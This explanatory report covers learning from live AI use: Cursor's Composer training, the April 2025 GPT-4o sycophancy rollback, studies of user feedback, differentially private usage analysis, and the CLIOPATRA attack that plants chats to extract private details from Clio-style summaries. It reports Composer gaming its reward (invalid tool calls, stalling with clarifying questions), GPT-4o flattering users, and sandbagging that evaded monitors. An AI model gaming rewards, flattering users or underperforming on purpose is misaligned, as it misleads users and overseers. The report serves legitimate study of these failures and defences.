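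Composer is a harder case because an agent can read files, run commands and edit many parts of a project. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. Before release, it tests the new version for serious regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches.

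Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparisons in the previous section, because both versions received the same mix of requests. But the gains are small, and Cursor does not report the number of users or the margins of error. The gains are also averages over everything Composer does, so they don't show how quickly live training would repair one particular failure.

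Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. In the second case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of responses with edits had fallen sharply.

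Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users with work to finish will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They add the condition that the reward must capture what users want. Monitoring could catch the clarifying questions because the share of responses with edits, an obvious metric, moved in the wrong direction. A trick that pleases users would not produce such a warning.

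Cursor has not replaced simulated training with live use either. It trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The tests show whether the model succeeded more clearly than a user's next message does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

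OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when users like the wrong behaviour. The company released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

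The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

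An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model considers a frank answer and a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while the predicted user ratings are 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70, even though the main signal's scores have not changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it uses.

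The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these comments against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

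The A/B test could not have been much of a safeguard, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. If users rate flattery highly, it will score well in both training and the test. A useful check has to measure something the training does not reward, such as whether the model corrects a mistaken user.

OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions therefore helped cause the problem and may also have helped reveal it, once the update had reached everyone and people had used it for a few days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it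 had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix, since the problem comes from how companies develop and train their models. It is unclear whether ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Still, the incident shows that good ratings are a poor reason to overrule people who have noticed something wrong.

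### How much noise there is in the signal

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's ratings, so they study public logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi used WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Complaints were common, particularly in long conversations, and praise was rare. Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality, because in both datasets the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found users congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused.

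Finding the feedback automatically adds more noise. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label whole conversations, it detected only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback. About 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback.

They then tested whether complaints help with training. For each version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests, and the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. In one version, the requests were random. In another, they were requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In a third, GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint when it wrote the new answer.

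The results depended on the test. Using WildChat data, Mistral scored 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when it trained on answers that took complaints into account, and 5.96 when it trained on random requests. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, training on random requests scored higher, at 56.2 to 31.8. Concentrating on requests that had drawn complaints, without using the text of the complaints, also never beat random requests on WildBench. With WildChat data, rewarding answers that drew praise and penalising those that drew complaints raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19.0 to 11.7 but lowered Vicuna's from 26.0 to 24.3.

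Liu and colleagues at New York University suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which may hurt when instructions are precise. This challenges the idea that complaints show where training helps most. However, the models were small, and the random requests also came with answers from a much stronger model, which accounts for much of the gain in every version.

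Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies partly in how researchers measure the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from real chats and asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

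Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong model to choose between the two improved answers without telling it about the complaint. When only the answer that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It often favoured stylistic changes. They propose that a model struggles to recognise a fix for an error it could not have found itself. If so, automatic judges would be worst at recognising the value of user feedback in the cases where it helps most.

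The figures from real chats have a weakness. Another model judged whether each answer had resolved the issue by checking it against the complaint, which favours answers written in response to that complaint. People agreed with its judgments only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa was 0.81 on a separate set of answers in which the researchers had planted known errors. The larger model benefited less from feedback on this set than in real chats, fixing 95.6% of errors with feedback and 86.3% without, but the evidence is much firmer.

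The planted errors also show how much the content of feedback matters. In a test on 400 answers, explaining how to fix the error raised the smaller model's success rate by about 32 percentage points. Pointing out the problem without a solution raised it by about 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 10. A thumbs-down is feedback of this last kind, and it contains far less information than a written complaint.

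Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves a single answer and did not train a model on it. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the New York University results are a reason to wait for a direct test. Their study also found that only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question, a limit that better measurement would not remove. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a legitimate complaint, but a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

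### Pooled learning and learning on the job

The larger promise of direct training is that one model could learn from every user, so each copy would benefit from more experience than any single worker could accumulate. Critics reply that this differs from how an employee learns. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued on his Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025 that language models do not improve with practice as people do. A model may pick up his preferences while they write an essay together, but it loses them when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then giving written notes to the next student.

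Patel expects that models able to learn on the job could combine what their copies learn, and in June 2025 he put even odds on human-like learning on the job by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that a company can train a skill like using a web browser once for everybody, but that most jobs depend on local knowledge. For example, a laboratory might need a model to recognise a certain cell in slides prepared its own way, and building a training process for every such task would not be worth the cost. The finding that about half of complaints concern an individual user's wishes supports him, because pooled updates cannot safely use that half.

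Others think the gap is narrower. Replying to Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn at work, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thinks current models are worse than people mainly because they are poor at checking their own work and need many more examples. In another reply, someone who helped write the forecast *AI 2027* imagined companies adding a training run on recent work every week and eventually every day, which is close to what Cursor now does with Composer. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that a model might not need to change its weights between releases. In its example, a model does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each, so 500,000 tokens of space would last 50 days. A newer model would then inherit the notes and compress them.

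An experiment could do much to settle this. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) distinguishes between learning in new domains and keeping up as the data for a familiar task changes, and a good test would cover both. A company could update one copy of a model from live use for six months and freeze another, giving both the same notes. It would then give both copies new tasks, some from organisations whose sessions were used in the training and some from organisations whose sessions were not. Specialists would grade the work without knowing which copy had done it.

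If the updated copy did better for both groups, pooled learning would have worked. If it helped the contributing organisations more, the updates would also have captured local knowledge. A tie would suggest that notes were enough. Patel's standard is higher, because he wants an AI video editor to understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. To test that, the experiment would also need a new hire doing the same tasks.

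## The case for provable privacy, and the attack on Clio's summaries

Tamkin and colleagues found no private details in the clusters they made from 5,000 chats, but another group of researchers, many of them at Google, would not release anything derived from private conversations on that evidence alone. They want a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one conversation, and the limit must hold even if every model in the system misbehaves.

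Their case begins with Clio's prompts, which include an instruction to leave out personal details. Nobody can list all the chats that would make a model ignore that instruction. Given Liu and colleagues' doubts about later models, the developer would also have to repeat the tests after every upgrade, and would still learn only about the chats it tested.

Stacking safeguards helps less when they tend to miss the same details. If four layers each missed one private detail in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one detail in 10,000 would get past all four. In Clio, however, three of the layers are language models handling text about the same chats, so a detail that gets past one may be more likely to get past the next. An attacker can also look for a message that gets past every layer.

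Database operators have long protected the people in their records by combining sampling, grouping and the removal of small groups, much as Clio does. According to *CLIOPATRA*, researchers have been breaking such schemes for just as long. A privacy proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy compares two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record, which here means a conversation. Call them x and x′. An analysis M, which includes some random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and for every set of possible results E:

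Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Either dataset can be x, so the rule limits changes in both directions. The privacy budget, ε, limits how many times more likely a result can become when one conversation is added or removed. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for rare results that exceed this limit. A developer might set it at 1 in 100,000.

Suppose a developer publishes the number of chats that mention a rare illness. The true count is 100 if Maria's chat is in the data and 99 if it isn't, so an attacker who knows about the other 99 could tell from an exact count whether hers is included. The developer therefore adds a random whole number z, chosen with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so small changes are more likely than large ones. If ε is 1, z is 0 about 46.2% of the time and 1 about 17.0% of the time. The published count is therefore 100 with a probability of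 about 46.2% if Maria's chat is in the data and 17.0% if it isn't, a ratio of e^1, or about 2.72.

An attacker who starts with an estimate of 50% should raise it to 73% after seeing 100, because 46.2 / (46.2 + 17.0) is 0.73. No other published number would justify a higher estimate. That ceiling would be 51% with ε at 0.04 and 99.3% with ε at 5, so a proof with a large ε guarantees very little privacy.

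### How Urania builds a summary

Urania, the system Liu and colleagues built, starts much as Clio does, by summarizing each chat in one sentence and embedding that sentence. These steps treat each chat separately, so one user's chat can't affect the summary or embedding of another's.

In ordinary k-means, each cluster centre is the average of its points, so a single unusual chat can move it. Urania uses a version of k-means that adds noise when it finds the centres. It then assigns each chat to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.

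Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the cluster if the result is below a cut-off. The noise sometimes puts an empty cluster above the cut-off. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, since skipping it would reveal that it was empty.

For a sample of chats in each remaining cluster, a model picks at most five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often the model chose each word, adds noise to the counts and keeps the top few words. The noise has to hide everything that one chat can change, and the limit of five means a chat can raise at most five counts by one each.

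The list could leak a secret if it contained a word that only one user had typed. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of building it. In one, they had a model suggest three to five words for each chat, added noise to each word's chat count, and kept only words whose noisy count passed a threshold. By their formula, with ε at 1, δ at 1 in 100,000 and five words per chat, the threshold is 55, so a word would need to be suggested for at least 56 chats to have a better-than-even chance of getting on the list. They also tried taking the list from WildChat, which uses none of the privacy budget but may miss new topics.

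A model writes each summary, a title and a two-sentence description, from the keywords alone. It is never given the chats, so it can't leak anything from them beyond the keywords, but it can still make things up. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) includes a test system modelled on Urania whose prompt forbids the model to invent examples, names or dates, or to claim that it has read the records.

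The centres, sizes and keyword counts each have their own budget, and Liu and colleagues prove that the total is the sum of the three. Suppose the budgets are 2, 1 and 1. One chat can then make a given set of centres at most e^2 times more likely, a set of sizes at most e times more likely given those centres, and a set of keyword counts at most e times more likely given both. It can therefore make the whole combination at most e^2 × e × e = e^4, or about 54.6, times more likely.

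Urania's keyword counts cover hundreds of clusters but add to the privacy loss only once, because each chat belongs to one cluster and removing it changes only that cluster's counts. The written summaries add no privacy loss, because a calculation that uses only private results can't reveal more than those results do. Losses add up across studies of the same chats, so a developer who runs ten studies with ε at 0.1 each has a total ε of at most 1. Clio has no comparable running total.

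The proof also covers prompt injection, in which text inside a chat takes control of the model that reads it. An attacker could make Urania's model choose absurd keywords for their own chat, but that chat would still contribute at most five words from the list.

### How much detail is lost

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS, the public chat collection described in the previous section. They treated the topics in the copy's summaries as correct and measured how many Urania also found. Each total in this table is the budget they varied plus 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

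| Setting | Total ε | Largest change in a result's likelihood | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 2,981 times | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 148 times | 8% |

Urania kept most of the topics only when its formal privacy guarantee was almost meaningless. Even the strictest setting gave only a weak guarantee, and it produced about 300 clusters, compared with about 3,700 at the loosest. Liu and colleagues blame the loss on the private version of k-means, which places some centres so badly that no chats end up near them. They also suspect that it drops certain kinds of conversation first, because a small cut in the privacy budget, from the loosest setting to the next, removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage.

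The remaining summaries are vaguer. When a user asked how to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal, the copy of Clio filed the chat under requests for scripting and command-line automation. Urania filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Urania also put a chat about whether the assistant spoke Russian under AI applications and open-source technology, perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. A model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time, but gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the model to notice the lost detail.

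Larger datasets help, because the noise in a count depends on ε and not on the number of chats. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini in which people made or edited images. They reported about 800 clusters and a total budget of at most 0.04 for all aggregate statistics. They also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each chat, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and published the noisy results for each cluster.

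Fixed questions suit a developer who already knows which failure to look for. In the invented date example, a grader flagged 240 errors before the fix and 30 after it. The noise added for a privacy budget of 0.1 would typically shift each count by about 14, so the improvement would still be obvious. A developer could publish prevalence figures like these with a strong privacy guarantee and lose almost no useful information.

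Finding an unknown failure is much harder. With a privacy budget of 1 for the keyword counts and a list of 200 words, the noise would typically give an unused word a count of about 25, so a real word needs to appear in more chats than that to stand out. A new fault that affects 20 of the sampled chats in a cluster could easily go unnoticed. The keyword list also consists of subjects, so it wouldn't include "wrong month length" unless someone had already thought of that problem.

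### Who counts as one record, and who checks

Urania protects one conversation at a time. If Maria had 40 conversations about her illness, ε, the limit on what the release could reveal about her, would be 40 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues list protection for all of a user's chats together as an open problem. *CLIOPATRA* names the lack of it as one of the obstacles to using Urania in practice.

Differential privacy also covers only what the developer releases. The raw chats sit on the company's servers, and users have to trust the company to run only the private analysis on them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system meant to remove that need for trust. Its processors encrypt their own memory and can prove to an outsider which program they are running.

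A user's device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the permitted processing steps, including the values of ε and δ. A key server running on protected hardware gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. Gemma, a small open-source model that also runs on protected hardware, turns each upload into a structured summary, and the software wipes the model's working state before the next upload. Other code then combines the summaries and adds noise. Google publishes the code and records the approved programs in a public log, so anyone can check what the server may do with an upload.

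In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) list finding failure modes as one purpose of their system, so their paper is more relevant to retraining than Urania's study of broad uses. The proof has gaps because it counts each upload as a separate record, assumes that the chip maker and Google don't collude, and doesn't cover information leaked by program timing or the length of encrypted files.

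The system is also small by the standards of a chatbot company. Slides from a June talk, published by the computing association USENIX (2026), give a limit of about 100,000 inputs per batch on ordinary processors, using a four-billion-weight version of Gemma. They also give a privacy budget of 1 for each user when the system discovers new labels. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists a later post, "Toward provably private learning from federated data" (2 October 2026), which suggests that Google is extending the approach from analysis to training.

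Not all of Google's research meets this standard. Tucker-Ray and colleagues mention ATLAS, another Google project, which used 15 million interactions with names and similar details removed. *CLIOPATRA* lists ATLAS, OpenAI and Microsoft systems among those that a similar attack could probably defeat, although the researchers did not test any of them.

### The attack on a copy of Clio

Before that attack, the evidence that Clio-like systems leak was thin. In a simple test, Liu and colleagues ran a copy of Clio and Urania each on about 100 synthetic chats, sometimes including one about a health problem, and then tried to tell from the summaries whether that chat had been included. Their detector scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance.

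*CLIOPATRA*, by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz, takes a more aggressive approach. It is due to appear at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. Kairouz works at Google and helped create Urania, so the study isn't wholly independent of that rival method. The other two work at University College London and the University of California, Riverside.

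Their attacker is an outsider who wants to learn one person's medical history. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and its minimum cluster size, can read the published cluster descriptions, and can open a few accounts to add chats to the data. The attacker designs these chats to end up in the same cluster as the target's chat and to make the models include the diagnosis in the cluster's description. The added chats also count towards the minimum size, so a cluster can pass the threshold with only one real person in it.

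The researchers used a local copy of Clio, built from its published prompts, rather than the live system. They ran it on 1,000 chats from WildChat plus one synthetic medical chat, with clusters averaging 50 chats. They repeated this for 100 different medical chats, which Claude had written from made-up patient records. Anthropic had retired one of Clio's original models, so the researchers tried four families of models in its place.

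The attack has two versions. In the first, the attacker searches the descriptions for the target's details and, if nothing matches, guesses the disease from the target's age, gender and symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time. In the second, the attacker names a disease only after finding it in a matching description.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Attacker names a disease from the description | Correct when the attacker names one |
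|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure of up to 65% therefore comes from a small Qwen model that wrote the chat summaries using prompts Anthropic had designed for Claude. Claude's figure of 17% is the better guide to Clio. The sample is also small, and 17 correct answers out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84%. Still, Clio is supposed to publish no private details, so an attack that succeeds one time in six is a serious failure.

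Much of the privacy loss happened at the first layer. Claude Haiku 3, the small model that Clio originally used to summarise chats, left the disease in 49 of the 100 summaries, the age in 22 and the gender in 53, despite the instruction to remove personal information. Later layers could leak only what remained in these summaries.

Larger datasets made the attack much less effective. In a test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version revealed the disease for 26 of the 100 targets when the copy processed 1,000 chats, for 8 when it processed 10,000, and for 2 when it processed 100,000. With more chats in the dataset, the planted ones often landed in a different cluster from the target. Planting more chats did not solve the attacker's problem, since Clio reads a sample of 50 summaries from each cluster. With 1,000 planted chats, the target would be in that sample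 only about 5% of the time.

The researchers argue that the two remaining cases still matter because privacy has to hold for every user, including unusual ones. Differential privacy sets this standard, which is reasonable for medical records. But their result also supports the narrower claim, in Clio's favour, that the average user's risk falls quickly as the dataset grows.

The researchers separately tested Clio's last safeguard, the model that audits cluster descriptions, on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the top score of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, did no better as the auditor.

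The auditor's reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common facts, and that the illnesses were ordinary. Its prompt encourages this reasoning, and one of the prompt's examples gives a 5 to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts in which nobody is named. The reasons make sense for a reader who knows nothing about the target, but a neighbour who already knows that a 47-year-old man has trouble breathing can learn far more from the same description. The risk depends on what the reader knows, so an auditor that sees only the description can't judge it.

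Someone could object that the attack uses a wider definition of private information than Clio's prompts, which mention names, places and phone numbers. The researchers reply that Clio is presented as preserving privacy in general. They also attacked 100 synthetic coding chats that contained API keys, which work like passwords for software services. The Claude version revealed 56 of the keys. The chats included instructions to reproduce the key exactly as written, which probably made them easier to attack than most.

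Urania did better but was not immune. The researchers gave it a keyword list that included all the diseases, which is a worst case. With ε at 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time with Claude and 15–51% with the other models, because the noise often led the description to include a disease that no chat had mentioned. With ε at 50, accuracy rose to 65% with Claude and 100% with Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that these privacy budgets are far too loose to guarantee anything, but the noise still protected people better than the model-based audit did.

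### Leaks when nobody is attacking

Cluster descriptions can also leak private information by accident. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by planting made-up secrets, or "canaries", in chats and checking whether they appeared in the descriptions. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic chats on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a canary, such as a fake email address, phone number or unusual phrase. Software grouped the chats into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples from it.

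Canaries appeared word for word in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of 1,835 canaries leaked, about one per cluster, because each description quoted just a few chats. A company would find the 2.8% leak rate for individual secrets much more reassuring than the 96% rate for clusters containing canaries, though the clusters are what it would publish.

Mehta then removed clusters with fewer than 25 chats and used pattern matching to delete email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and canary-like text. No canaries leaked after that. Published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32, which is a loss for developers looking for new failures.

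The result of zero is weaker than it looks because the filter was built to recognize the canaries' format. Real secrets come in forms that nobody has listed, and Mehta warns that pattern matching misses paraphrases and descriptions, such as a developer's town and the date of a post about a start-up. Clio doesn't quote its users, so the 96% figure does not apply to it. Mehta's recommendation to avoid quotation is easy to follow, and a reference version that listed only keywords avoided the problem. The benchmark would be more useful to Clio's critics if it also counted paraphrased secrets, because in CLIOPATRA the models sometimes changed "pyelonephritis" to "kidney infection".

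### Anthropic's pilot and its audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack would be, acknowledged the general risk and listed possible defences, including better filters for sensitive content in both the chat summaries and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that opened the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to outsiders. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as possibly the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The partners were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied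 Claude.ai chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The researchers wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them. The researchers never saw a conversation and received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic's staff had checked by hand. Staff removed or edited fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say in what the researchers published.

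Stanford's study examined where collaboration with Claude breaks down, which is close to searching for failures. Over half of the conversations involved tasks that affected other people or were hard to undo, and legal and financial advice were prominent among them. Anthropic published the cluster data from all three studies.

Before the release, Anthropic gave the clusters and a written account of the privacy risks to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or cause any of the harms the account described. Anthropic reports that they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the cluster couldn't be tied to a person, small group or organisation. But it plans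 to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely to copy wording, and run the same linking test on future releases.

In the written account, Anthropic also defines harm as linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group, or revealing an organisation's secrets. Some leaks are acceptable under this definition. If a cluster of 100 chats is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", a reader can work out that the remaining chat was "high", even though Anthropic hid that number. Anthropic counts this as a problem only if it leads to one of these harms. Differential privacy would add noise to the percentages so that nobody could be sure of this inference.

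Anthropic called the kind of attack in CLIOPATRA possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the question or the timing. The chats would have to be picked in the random sample, cluster tightly enough to meet the minimums, and pass automated and human checks. As for dishonest researchers, Anthropic noted that researchers don't run the queries themselves and that every study is run on WildChat first.

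The researchers still object that opening the tool to outsiders and publishing the results gives people outside the company, including the researchers involved and people they know, both the means and a motive to plant chats. They think Clio's privacy now depends on how hard it is to insert perhaps millions of conversations. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale.

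Both sides have a point, but the arithmetic favours Anthropic when the attacker is an outsider. Suppose a study samples 250,000 chats from 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker would need to plant almost 20,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. If it were sampled, the 100,000-chat test suggests that the attack would work on about 2% of targets, so the attacker would expect about one success in 20,000 attempts.

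In a narrower study, such as one whose filter kept only chats about a rare illness, the sample might include most of the matching chats, and the dataset would be closer in size to the 1,000 chats in the experiment. Anthropic considered the person who plants chats and the dishonest researcher separately, so it didn't address a partner who passes the research question to someone who plants chats. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the samples date from April and May, so a partner could have known the question before the sampling started. The Imperial team could not have tested this, because it received finished clusters and could not add chats to the data.

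### An experiment that could settle it

Anthropic could run the missing test on its own system. Staff would create 300 fictional users, each with a chat containing a private fact, and put these chats directly into a real sample of 250,000 chats. Two outside teams, each allowed to plant up to a million chats, would then try to recover the facts. One team would know only what Anthropic publishes after a study, and the other would know the question and the dates in advance. The test would use the current models, the new cluster minimums and the usual human review.

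If the informed team recovered none of the 300 facts, the true recovery rate would probably be below 1%, even for people whose chats were in the sample. The next team might still think of a better attack, as supporters of formal guarantees would rightly object, but the practical case against Clio would be much weaker. A few successes would show that research partners need either a formal limit or much less detail.

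The experiment should also measure how much harder it is to find failures with a provably private system. Staff could add a known failure to 50, 200 and 1,000 of the chats, then run the data through both Clio and a version of Urania with a privacy budget of 1 for each user. If Urania's clusters revealed the failure at 200 chats, there would be little reason to keep relying on prompts for privacy. If they revealed it only at 1,000 and Clio's revealed it at 50, the developer would know how many more chats must contain a failure before a provably private system can find it.

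## Whether clusters and classifiers find the failures that matter

Privacy rules can hide failures, but a developer who could read every chat would still have trouble finding them. There may be a few dozen real failures among 100,000 ordinary answers, and the models that search for them also make mistakes. Clusters can suggest which failures to look for, but developers need a grader to count them.

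### From a failure category to a fixed grader

A grader starts from a short definition. For example, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI define "confirmation hacking" as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. Someone then has to decide how to grade borderline cases. For the hypothetical date fault, the rubric would need to cover a chatbot that answers "mid-October" and one that counts the starting day because the user's contract does. The developer can have people label a few hundred chats, including near misses, and revise the rubric until the grader mostly agrees with their labels.

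The developer then freezes the grader, using the same prompt and model for every later count. Otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the chatbot. OpenAI altered its graders after launching GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute that model's old test scores before comparing them with GPT-5.4's. Their graders run on GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering, and label only the final response in a conversation.

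For honesty failures, the grader also receives the chatbot's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The category "fabricated facts" depends on this reasoning because it covers only claims that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. This evidence may not always be available. In April 2026 OpenAI added tests of its monitors to GPT-5.2's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. In the tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the monitors missed cases because the written reasoning did not reveal what the model was doing.

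The definition and sample can change a prevalence figure a great deal. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts deception by GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6% of real traffic, counting lies about tools, invented facts, overconfidence, reward hacking and false claims of background work. The five closest categories in the later paper by Williams and colleagues add up to about 0.6% for the same model. The two figures come from different traffic, and the card's list of categories is not complete, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer who compared them directly would wrongly conclude that deception had fallen sharply.

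Graders also raise false alarms. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on a test of hateful content and traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers made the opposite mistake with translations, missing sexually explicit text.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a failure occurs in 35 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. It then flags 35 real failures and about 100 good responses, so only about 26% of its flags are real. If it also misses one failure in five, that share falls to about 22%.

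The share of flags that are real failures is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the prevalence of the failure, s is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is the grader's false-alarm rate. When a failure is rare, most flags are false alarms. The table assumes that the grader catches every real failure, so s = 1.

| Real failures per 100,000 | Share of flags that are real, 0.1% false alarms | Share of flags that are real, 0.001% false alarms |
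|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 75% |
| 35 | 26% | 97% |
| 322 | 76% | 99.7% |

OpenAI's graders must have a false-alarm rate well below 0.1% in at least some categories, because they flagged extremist content in only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses. The false-alarm rate can't be higher than the total rate of flags. The flag rate doesn't show how many of the flags were correct, though. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and report no error rates for them.

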